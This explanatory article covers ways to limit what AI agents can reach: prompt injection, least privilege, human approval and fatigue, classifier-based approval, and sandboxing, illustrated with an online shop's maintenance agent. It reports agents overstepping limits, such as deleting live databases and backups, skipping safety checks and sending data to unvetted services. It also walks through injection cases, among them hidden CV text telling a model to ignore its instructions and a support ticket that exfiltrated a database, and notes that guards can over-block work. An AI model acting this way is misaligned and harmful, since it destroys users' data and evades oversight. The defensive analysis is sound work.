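# Isolating AI agents from critical systems and limiting what they can reach

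## What an agent can reach and why its reach is limited by design

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, sees the result, and chooses the next action until the task is finished. Companies give agents access to code, databases, mailboxes and live servers so that they can do the work instead of only talking about it. With that access, a wrong guess by the model or an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a file can damage real systems. So the people who build agents try to limit beforehand what an agent can reach, to keep the harm small when something goes wrong. Most of their methods come from computer security, where engineers have dealt with untrusted programs since the days of shared mainframes, but several of the assumptions behind those methods hold less well for agents.

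An online shop might run a maintenance agent that reads alerts from the shop's monitoring software and support tickets from customers. The agent can query the customer database, edit the shop's code and restart its servers. One night, it receives an alert that checkout is failing for some customers.

### The loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses software developer Simon Willison's definition of an agent, which is that it "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The shop's agent would work in much the same way.

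The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the alert. It sends this to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function or command with given arguments. Here the request might be a database query for the last hour's failed orders. The model doesn't run anything itself. The harness runs the query, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the lengthened prompt back. The model might then request the source file that calculates sales tax. The loop ends when the model returns a message instead of a tool call. Bolin notes that it may have made hundreds of calls by then.

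What an agent can do depends on the permissions of the harness, which carries out the model's requests. The harness runs under a user's account and holds passwords or tokens for the services it calls. When it passes the model's query to the customer database, it logs in with one of these credentials, and the database checks the login and returns the rows. The login doesn't show who came up with the query or whether the query was appropriate. If an engineer started the harness from an administrator's account, every tool call runs with administrator permissions.

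The harness also may not restrict every tool it offers. Codex has a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, processes and networks the code inside it can reach, but Bolin explains that it covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself supplies. Many tools come from MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Those tools run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

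An agent's standing instructions usually include written rules, such as a warning never to touch the live database. Pirch and colleagues point out that only the model applies these rules, so text that arrives later can override them. By contrast, an agent whose database account lacks delete permission cannot delete data through that account, whatever the model has read.

### How an agent differs from an ordinary program

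Someone can inspect what an ordinary program does before granting it permissions. The developer of a phone app, for example, picks from a fixed set of permissions, and a reviewer can read the code to see whether the app needs them. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, observe that an agent offers nothing comparable to inspect, because it starts with a request in plain language and the model works out the steps as it goes.

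One example is a browser agent whose user asks it to comment on issue 745 in a code-hosting service, saying that the work is done. The narrowest workable permission would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but access nothing else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs to read it but not write. The right permission depends on what the user asks for, so it can't be set before the request and changes with the next one. Wiping the agent's context and starting afresh for each request would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

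The other difference is in the input. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an old attack on websites. In SQL injection, a visitor types database commands into a form, and the site runs them. Developers learned to send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database engine never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives one run of text and predicts what comes next. Codex does label the parts of a prompt by role (system, developer, user, assistant), but Bolin describes the label as a sign of how much weight the content should carry. An attacker can therefore try to write text that outweighs the legitimate instructions.

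Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has added hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model receives the hidden text in the same stream as the recruiter's request and may act on it. At worst, this wastes an interview, but if the model can call tools, the attacker could do as much harm through it as they could with direct access to those tools.

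Agents are useful partly because they follow some of the instructions they come across while working. A tool's documentation is a set of instructions from outside, and an agent that ignored it could not use the tool. An agent that reads issue 745 and finds that it depends on another issue should read that one too. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest that legitimate instructions differ from attacks in where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Today's agents keep poor track of where text came from. When Pirch and colleagues examined four popular open-source agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw), all four mixed trusted and untrusted text in a single context.

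David C thinks it's quite possible that developers will never fix prompt injection as completely as they fixed SQL injection. Pirch and colleagues go further and treat the model as a wholly untrusted user, so the rest of the software must stay secure whatever the model does. This design assumption is justified even if models rarely fail, as long as nobody can rule the failure out.

### Where the harm comes from

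Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risks by their source: the user, the model, and outside attackers.

Users can cause harm through carelessness as well as malice. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving the company's coding agent a prompt from a supposed colleague. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 trials. A filter that looks for departures from the user's wishes could not catch this, because the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits outside the model would have prevented the leak: blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach.

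The model can also do damage that nobody asked for. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such cases. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and in a third it tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all of these to overeagerness. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* reports a more damaging case at PocketOS, which makes booking software for rental businesses. According to the company's founder, a coding agent found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted a live database volume along with its backups. Better models will not necessarily prevent this. Anthropic writes that they make fewer plain mistakes but are also better at reaching the goal in ways that nobody thought to forbid.

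One demonstration of an attack by an outsider involved an agent that closely resembles the shop's. The firm General Analysis connected Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to a database at the hosting company Supabase, and a developer asked the agent to list the latest support tickets. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, explains that the agent's database login bypassed all the rules about who may see which rows, and that the same agent read text customers had written. One ticket contained instructions that, according to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), directed the agent's tools to fetch private data and write it into a field the attacker could read. The login's permissions failed as a boundary because they let a job that needed only a list of tickets reach every table.

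Opinions differ on which source deserves most attention. Willison, writing in August 2026, distinguished accidents from prompt injection and worried more about injection. Accidents strike at random, while an attacker picks the target and keeps trying, so injection may be the greater danger even though, in the cases just described, the accidents happened in real work and the injection was a researchers' exercise. Attackers are clearly interested. In February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, according to a count cited by Pirch and colleagues. The ranking matters less for the design of limits, because a password that the agent never holds is safe from a careless user, an overeager model and a thief alike.

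### Likelihood and damage

The risk of running an agent depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it would do. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most damage an agent could do with the access it has, whatever the cause. Anthropic reports that training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but the blast radius keeps growing because companies give more access to more capable agents. By 2026 it was routine for Anthropic's model to have enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which Anthropic would have refused to allow a year earlier.

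Even a low failure rate can produce several bad failures when an agent handles many tasks. If each task goes badly wrong with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose the shop's agent handles 200 alerts and tickets a day and fails badly once in 10,000. Over a year, that is 73,000 tasks and about seven expected bad failures, and the chance of a year without any is below one in a thousand. Halving the failure rate still leaves three or four. Attackers make failures more likely because their attempts are not random. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a guard that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, where the attacker looks for the other 1%.

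The shop therefore has to ask what one bad failure would cost. The scale in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives some fixed points. Zero is an action that the user can fully reverse and that stays within the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7. Ten is irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code. With an administrator's access, the shop's agent could reach the top of that scale by several routes:

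- It could delete or falsify orders, prices and customer accounts, or copy out every customer's name and address. Backups can repair a deletion, but nothing recalls a leak.
- It could delete the backups too, if the same account controls them.
- It could put a flaw or a back door into the code that the shop then serves to every visitor.
- It could shut down the servers, or start hundreds of new ones at the shop's expense.
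- It could use or give away the shop's stored credentials, which would carry the damage on to the payment provider and the email service.
- It could switch off the alerts and erase the logs that would have shown the rest, and create new accounts with the same powers.

None of this requires an ingenious model or a brilliant attacker. Each item is a command that an administrator may legitimately give.

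The blast radius also depends on capability, because a more capable agent can do more damage with the same permissions. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the blast radius too high. The blast radius of a useful agent cannot be reduced to zero, because the access an agent needs to repair a system also lets it damage that system. Anthropic also counts the work an agent is prevented from doing as a loss.

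### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT faced a version of this problem in 1975, when many people shared one computer and any of their programs might misbehave. They wrote that nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, and so offered eight design principles that make flaws fewer and less serious. Three of these principles come up in almost every discussion of agents.

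Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, now called the blast radius. An agent investigating failed checkouts, for example, needs to read recent orders but does not need to be able to delete backups.

Complete mediation is the principle that a system must check that every access to every object is authorized, including during start-up and recovery. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of shortcuts that reuse an earlier approval. For an agent, the principle means that a check on the command line does little if another tool can reach the same files unchecked. A check can also fail if the agent can change it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe such a flaw in Amp, a coding agent that could edit its own settings file, including the list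 of commands it could run without asking. They recommend that the agent be unable to change such files and that a person approve any edit.

Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. This makes omissions easier to notice. If an administrator forgets an entry on an allowlist, a list of what is permitted, some legitimate task fails, somebody complains, and the administrator adds the entry. With a list of forbidden things, a missing entry breaks nothing, so the gap may stay open until someone exploits it.

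Saltzer and Schroeder presented their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and the record of agents suggests that builders have often missed these warnings. Christodorescu and colleagues analysed eleven attacks on commercial agents and traced about half of them to a breach of least privilege. In all eleven, information also flowed where it should not have.

Permissions alone do not explain the Supabase demonstration, because the agent used a valid login for something its user never wanted. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described the same pattern in 1988, based on events about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory. The company's billing records were stored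 there too. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. That user had no right to write to the file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

Hardy finds no faulty line of code to blame. The compiler had been correct until somebody widened its permissions. The trouble was that it "serves two masters". It had one authority from the company, for the statistics, and another from the user, for the output, but no way to specify which one to use. Patching the rules did not help much, and the conditions under which a program could open a file eventually grew to fourteen logical operators. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both names a file and grants the right to use it. The user would hand over a capability for the output file, and since the user had none for the billing records, the mistake could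 not have happened.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to doors that have no keys and open by themselves for anyone with the right to enter. A program has ambient authority when it can do something merely because of where it runs or which user it runs as, though nobody granted that power for the current task. An agent that an engineer starts from a terminal typically has a lot of ambient authority, because it inherits access to the engineer's files and any stored credentials.

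*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies Hardy's analysis to coding agents, whose two masters are the person who installed the agent and whatever text or tool description it retrieved last. Recent papers define a confused deputy slightly differently. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), it is an agent with legitimate authority that planted text turns to an attacker's purpose. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves the term for cases where a user borrows the agent's powers. If *R* is the set of permitted pairs of subject and resource, the condition is that (user, resource) lies outside *R* while (agent, resource) lies inside it. For example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and the agent, which has access, looks it up. The shop's agent is vulnerable in both ways, because a customer's ticket can misdirect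 it and a junior employee can ask it for something above the employee's own clearance.

It is less clear how far Hardy's remedy applies to language models. Separating the compiler's two authorities made it safe because ordinary code uses the capability it was written to use. A language model chooses which capability to use, and the text it reads can influence that choice. If it has one capability for the customer database and another for replying to tickets, a malicious ticket may still persuade it to use both in sequence. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises builders to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack rather than expect a cure. Capabilities still help limit the impact, since a model cannot misuse one it does not hold.

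### Where the limit can sit

Builders have five main answers to the question of where to put the limit:

- A person can approve each risky tool call before the harness runs it.
- The agent can work in an isolated environment, out of reach of the systems that matter.
- The agent can hold only the permissions that its present task needs.
- The program around the model can keep untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions, for instance by fixing the steps before the model reads any of it.
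- The builder can rely on the model's trained conduct, with monitoring to catch what goes wrong.

Most builders combine these five approaches. Christodorescu and colleagues find that current practice combines defences in the model, in the surrounding system and under the user's control. Anthropic relies more on the model wherever it cannot isolate the agent. The disagreement is over which approach must still work if the others fail.

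## Having a person approve actions

Human approval is meant to prevent an agent from doing serious harm through actions it is permitted to take. Limits on access can't separate these actions from the agent's ordinary work, because an administrator grants permission in advance for a whole type of action, such as restarting servers. Whether a particular restart is a good idea depends on what is happening at the time.

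### Permitted actions that are still wrong

Microsoft gives an example from Azure SRE Agent, its agent for investigating and repairing faults in cloud systems. The agent had instructions to deallocate virtual machines, which means stopping them and releasing their hardware, but only after each machine passed five safety checks. It had completed three of the checks when the logging service went down. It should have stopped and called a person, but it matched the situation to a past case in which deallocation had been safe, and went ahead. Nobody had attacked the agent, and it had stolen no credentials. Microsoft concludes that the agent had the authority to deallocate machines but took the wrong action.

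To prevent this with permissions alone, Microsoft would have had to forbid deallocation, which was part of the agent's job. The action was wrong because the checks were incomplete, but an ordinary access rule considers only who is acting on what. An engineer who saw the request with only three checks beside it could have refused. Microsoft had an approval policy, but it didn't intercept the path the agent's action took.

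An action can also be wrong because of the steps that led to it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the auditor. An instruction planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the report would break the user's restriction to summary totals. The user, who set that restriction, can refuse if the approval prompt shows what is in the file.

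Requiring approval protects a system only if software enforces the requirement. In July 2025, tech entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit when he found, on the ninth day, that it had deleted his live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and according to SFist (2025) the agent had also been told to show every proposed change before making it. Both rules were only text instructions to the model, and no software required Lemkin's approval before the deletion could run.

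The deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 had the same gap. The agent sent its request straight to the company's hosting provider, Railway, which carried it out without asking anyone to confirm. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote afterwards, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing," as quoted in The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*. Neither case is evidence against human approval, because no one had the chance to refuse the action.

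### What products ask people to approve

At launch, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could read files freely but needed the user's approval for each file write, shell command and network request.

Some products ask the user to approve an agent's whole plan before the first step. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its permission prompts, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single requests. Part of the difference may be that people have opinions about plans and few about routine commands. Microsoft points out that an agent can change its plan between any two tool calls, and everything after the approval runs unchecked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets a person either confirm an action or take back control and change its details before it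 runs.

Another arrangement lets an agent propose changes but not apply them. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker of KloudStax recommends this for agents that manage infrastructure. The agent can write a change and do a trial run to see what it would alter, but the change must go through the same review and automated pipeline as an engineer's before it is applied. If the agent's credentials don't allow it to apply changes, the safeguard doesn't depend on an approval prompt appearing at the right moment.

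Azure SRE Agent sorts commands by type. According to Microsoft's documentation, read-only commands run immediately, commands that change something wait for approval in the agent's Review mode, and delete commands never run. A person who wants to delete something has to do it in the Azure portal. Customers can also choose an Autonomous mode, in which changes don't wait for approval. In the documentation's example, an alert for high memory use on a live service fires at 3:47 a.m. The agent investigates and recommends a restart, listing its evidence: memory has climbed since 1:30, there are no recent deployments, and a restart solved a similar problem in January. The agent's message has Approve and Deny buttons below the evidence.

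This rule is easy to apply because it depends only on the type of command, but it treats all changes alike. A request to restart a spare test machine waits in the same queue as a request to change the main database.

### Approval fatigue

The more requests people see, the less attention they pay to each one. Agent developers call this approval fatigue, and Anthropic noticed it within weeks of launching Claude Code. Users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%.

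A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. Anthropic gathered better evidence by having 1,053 paid testers do coding work without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the result while announcing that it would make an automated alternative the default. Still, fatigue would explain why testers refused less often later in a session.

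Reviewers were more careful in other experiments. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, the volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. Reviewers probably did better in these studies because bad requests were common, while Anthropic's testers met one in a long run of harmless ones, which is closer to real work.

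More informative prompts help people reject unsafe requests. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people approved 55% of unsafe requests with the conventional prompt and 32.5% when they also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps. With a version that stated the combined consequence in one sentence, they approved 24.2%, though the study was too small to establish this further improvement. People took a median of 33 to 39 seconds to judge the fuller prompts, against 16 for the conventional one. Many prompts in use are much less informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files.

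Asking a person to approve more actions can make an agent less safe, because reviewers tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) bases this conclusion on a model of reviewer fatigue, not on tests of real reviewers. Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose one system asks about every command, and its tired reviewer refuses 5% of the dangerous ones. Another asks about only a few commands and fails to flag 30% of the dangerous ones, but its fresh reviewer refuses 17% of those it does flag. The second system stops about 12% of dangerous commands, more than twice as many as the first, but still lets about 88% through.

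Sandboxing an agent can reduce how often a person has to approve its actions. When Anthropic ran Claude Code's commands in an operating-system sandbox that confined writing to the workspace and blocked the network by default, the number of permission prompts fell by 84%.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often in the middle of a task. They watch where the work is going and step in when it drifts, rather than judging each step. This kind of supervision requires someone who is paying attention and can read the commands. Anthropic expects it to get harder as commands grow more ambitious and users run several agents at once. Anthropic also considers approval unsuitable for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, because a typical user can't be expected to judge a shell command.

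Asking people to set rules in advance has not worked well either. One group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went beyond the task, and overall they blocked only about 40% of such actions. Some of these actions may have been welcome, since nearly everyone in the study approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

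Employers can reduce reviewer fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks, choosing people with the expertise to judge the output, and excluding anyone who benefits from an approval.

### Letting a model approve

If people approve nearly every action, a second model might review actions better than they do. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model this way, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026.

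Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that immediately runs tool calls that can't change anything, such as reading a file. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because version control keeps the earlier versions and people can review the changes. All other calls, including shell commands and network requests, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block the action. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because they could contain planted instructions.

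The classifier works in two passes. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, it wrongly blocked 8.5% of the benign ones. The second pass reasons at more length about whatever the first flagged, which cuts that share to 0.4% but lets more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the classifier missed 6.6% with the first pass alone and 17% with both. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both passes could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

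In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For instance, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the code's history. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person.

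Anthropic later reported better figures. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The safety company Apollo Research then attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the sessions may have differed in other ways.

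Outside researchers tested auto mode on harder cases and got much worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits of the job were not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond those limits. More than a third of all the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't check, and agents often edited a file when the usual command was unavailable. Among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70% of the bad ones and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload. Their test also dates from April 2026, before Anthropic's later changes. Even so, it covers a common situation, because few people spell out the limits of a request.

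A command's text may also not show what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that clears out old build files. A configuration file sets what counts as old, so the same command deletes only those files in one project but the source code in another. The paper's system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace and runs the command there with the network off. It then gives the approving model a short report of which files changed, which protected files the command read and where it tried to connect. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

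Wu and colleagues replaced the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode with Caper, keeping the agent and the approving model the same. Harmful outcomes fell from 14.8% to 10.0% of tasks on a general benchmark, and from 62.7% to 6.9% on tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool. Neither model was Anthropic's, so the figures compare the two designs and don't measure Anthropic's product. A malicious tool could evade Caper by behaving well during the trial and doing its damage later.

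Microsoft is building a guard for Azure SRE Agent that scores each proposed action on the operation, the target and the supporting evidence. Restarting a machine is less serious than deallocating it, a disposable test machine matters less than one that a live service depends on, and a current, corroborated finding is stronger evidence than a missing check. Low-risk actions with current evidence go ahead, while actions on critical targets or with insufficient evidence wait for a person to approve them. In the virtual-machine case, the incomplete checks should have been enough to stop the action.

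Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design. The evidence comes from logs and other tool results, which Anthropic hides from its classifier because attackers can write in them. A guard that reads this evidence can detect a missing check, but an attacker may also be able to give it false evidence that the check was done. Guards can also be too cautious. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites a test in which models that judged proposed actions held up authorized work far more often than they allowed unsafe work. For high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

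### Undo as a safeguard

If people can easily reverse an action, nobody needs to judge it beforehand. The PocketOS deletion did so much damage partly because the agent used a programming interface that had no undo. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that when someone deleted a storage volume on Railway's website, the company kept it for 48 hours so they could restore it, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. It also made the backups look unavailable. Railway recovered the data, but the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. On 1 May 2026, Railway (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for the interface, and it now delays the deletion of backups too.

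People also have to know when they can undo an action. Replit's agent said that the deletion was irreversible, and Lemkin seems to have believed it, although The Stack found a rollback feature in Replit's introductory documentation. Replit recovered the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a university blog.

Relying on the agent to undo its own mistakes is risky. Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, a file system that shows the agent what each command changed and lets it reverse the change. In 102 tasks with hidden harm, the agent reversed something in 66, and 35% of the tasks still ended in harm. Reversing a change also doesn't help once a password or customer list has leaked.

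### Which of the shop's actions need a person

The online shop's maintenance agent handles 200 alerts and tickets a day. If each one led to ten prompts and each prompt took 16 seconds, the median for a conventional prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues, somebody would spend about nine hours a day clicking. The shop could instead sort the agent's actions by how much damage they can do and whether anyone can reverse them:

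| Treatment | Actions |
|---|---|
| Run at once | Read recent orders, logs and source code |
| Run at once, with an undo | Edit code on a separate branch; label tickets; hide a product listing; restart one of several web servers; go back to the previous release of the shop's code |
| Wait for a person | Put new code live; change the structure of the database; correct prices or orders in bulk; send anything outside the company |
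| Impossible for the agent | Delete backups; erase customer records for good; switch off alerts or logs; create accounts; read stored passwords; change its own permissions |

The last row contains actions that the agent never needs for its job and that would disable the other safeguards. Asking a person to approve them would only create a chance that someone tired says yes. Messages to customers need a person's approval because the agent reads both strangers' tickets and private records, and a leak can't be undone. In practice, the agent can pass its findings to the support staff, who answer the customer anyway. New servers need a spending cap more than an approval. Thakker mentions agents on one engineer's account that spent roughly $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in about 36 hours.

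Whether an action needs approval can depend on the circumstances as well as the type of action. Restarting one web server is harmless while the others are running, so the agent may do it without approval after checking that they are. If the check fails because the monitoring service is down, a person must approve the restart. This rule would have saved Microsoft's virtual machine.

On the night when checkout fails, the agent reads the failed orders, finds a fault in the sales tax calculation, and writes and tests a fix on a separate branch, all without asking anyone. It then sends the on-call engineer one approval request with the changed lines, the test results and how to reverse the release. If one task in 20 ends in such a request, the shop has ten decisions a day, and its engineers have time to spend several minutes on each.

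If the engineer is asleep, the request waits. If the latest release caused the fault, the agent can restore the previous release by itself, so customers can pay again while the fix waits until morning. If the fault is older, checkout stays broken for some customers until somebody wakes up. The shop has to weigh those lost sales against the risk of letting the agent deploy new code on its own.

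## Running the agent in an isolated environment

Unlike human approval, an isolated environment doesn't depend on someone being awake and paying attention. The builder decides beforehand which files, networks and systems the agent can reach, and ordinary software blocks access to everything else. As long as the blocking works, it stops the agent whether the model made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions.

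Microsoft summarises this position as "The environment is the policy." Its engineers reached it through their work on Azure SRE Agent, which they redesigned after failures caused by normal agent behaviour rather than clever attacks. In one test, the agent had to interpret a screenshot attached to an alert. It had no tool for reading images, so it sent the screenshot to a free text-recognition service it found on the public internet and read the text that came back. The image was only test data, but the agent might have done the same with a customer's screenshot, leaving it on the server of a company that nobody had vetted.

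The agent's instructions prohibited it from sending data out, but the machine it ran on had an open network connection. Microsoft fixed this by moving the agent's code into a closed environment that blocks connections to any outside destination not on an approved list. The agent can still try to call the text-recognition service, but the environment blocks the request.

Limiting the destinations an agent can reach doesn't require telling good actions from bad ones, as filtering its actions does. Microsoft adds that companies already limit people this way, since they don't give operators full control of the servers just because they promise to be careful. Anthropic says that a tight boundary lets builders relax supervision, and it publishes a ready-made environment where Claude Code can run unattended, without approval prompts.

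The argument holds only if the boundary covers every route by which the agent can act and the agent can't change the boundary. Both conditions often fail. Pirch and colleagues found that IronClaw, an open-source agent built with security as its main goal, sandboxed the tools it called directly but not those it called through an MCP server. Of the four agents they examined, only NemoClaw put the whole agent in a sandbox and filtered all of its network traffic.

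### What each kind of sandbox shares with its host

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the computer they run on. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and what each program can access. To open a file or connect to a network, a program must send the kernel a request, known as a system call. A program that can reach a flaw in the kernel may be able to take over the whole machine.

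| Method | What it still shares with the host |
|---|---|
| Process sandbox (Seatbelt, bubblewrap, seccomp) | The kernel, and whichever files the rules leave visible |
| Container | The kernel |
| gVisor | The kernel, but only through a small set of calls that gVisor makes itself |
| MicroVM | The processor, the memory and the software that runs virtual machines, plus a few simple virtual devices |
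| Full virtual machine | The same, usually with more virtual devices |
| Separate machine or cloud account | The network, and any credentials that work on both sides |

A process sandbox runs a program directly on the host and has the kernel refuse some of its requests. Seatbelt does this on macOS. On Linux, bubblewrap starts a program with a restricted view of the files and the network, and seccomp blocks chosen types of system call. The makers of gVisor, a stronger kind of sandbox, warn that a program confined this way is "one system call away from host compromise", because an attacker can exploit a flaw in any call the rules allow. Someone sandboxing a web server can work out which calls it needs and block the others, but a coding agent runs whatever commands the task requires, so its sandbox has to allow most calls.

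Claude Code's built-in sandbox is of this type. According to Anthropic's documentation, it covers shell commands and any programs they start, but not the agent's own file tools or MCP servers. Commands can write only to the project folder and a few others, but by default they can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords. These defaults would have left the employee's cloud credentials readable in the phishing exercise in which Claude Code sent them off. The only barrier would have been the network rule, and in the ordinary manual mode the decision about each new address would have fallen to the user who had just pasted in the attacker's prompt.

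The sandbox is also off until the user turns it on. If it can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, which engineers call failing open. An administrator can make the program fail closed instead, so that it refuses to start without the sandbox.

A container is an isolated set of processes that normally shares the host's kernel. Linux builds it from namespaces, which let the processes see only their own files, network connections and fellow processes, and control groups, which cap how much processor time, memory and other resources they can use. A container looks like a separate computer from inside, but all its system calls still go to the host's kernel. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* notes that programs have escaped from containers through flaws in the kernel.

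Coding agents are harder to isolate with containers because they often need to start containers of their own, for example to test a web application together with its database. According to Docker, which makes widely used container software, the usual way to allow this is to run the outer container in privileged mode, which dramatically weakens the isolation.

gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements most of Linux in the language Go. When a program in the sandbox asks for its own process number, for example, the Sentry looks the number up in its own table and answers without involving the host at all. For some requests it has to call the host's kernel, but it never passes the program's own system call through, and the host allows it only a limited set of calls. An attacker would have to find one flaw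 in the Sentry and another in the host's kernel, and the two share no code.

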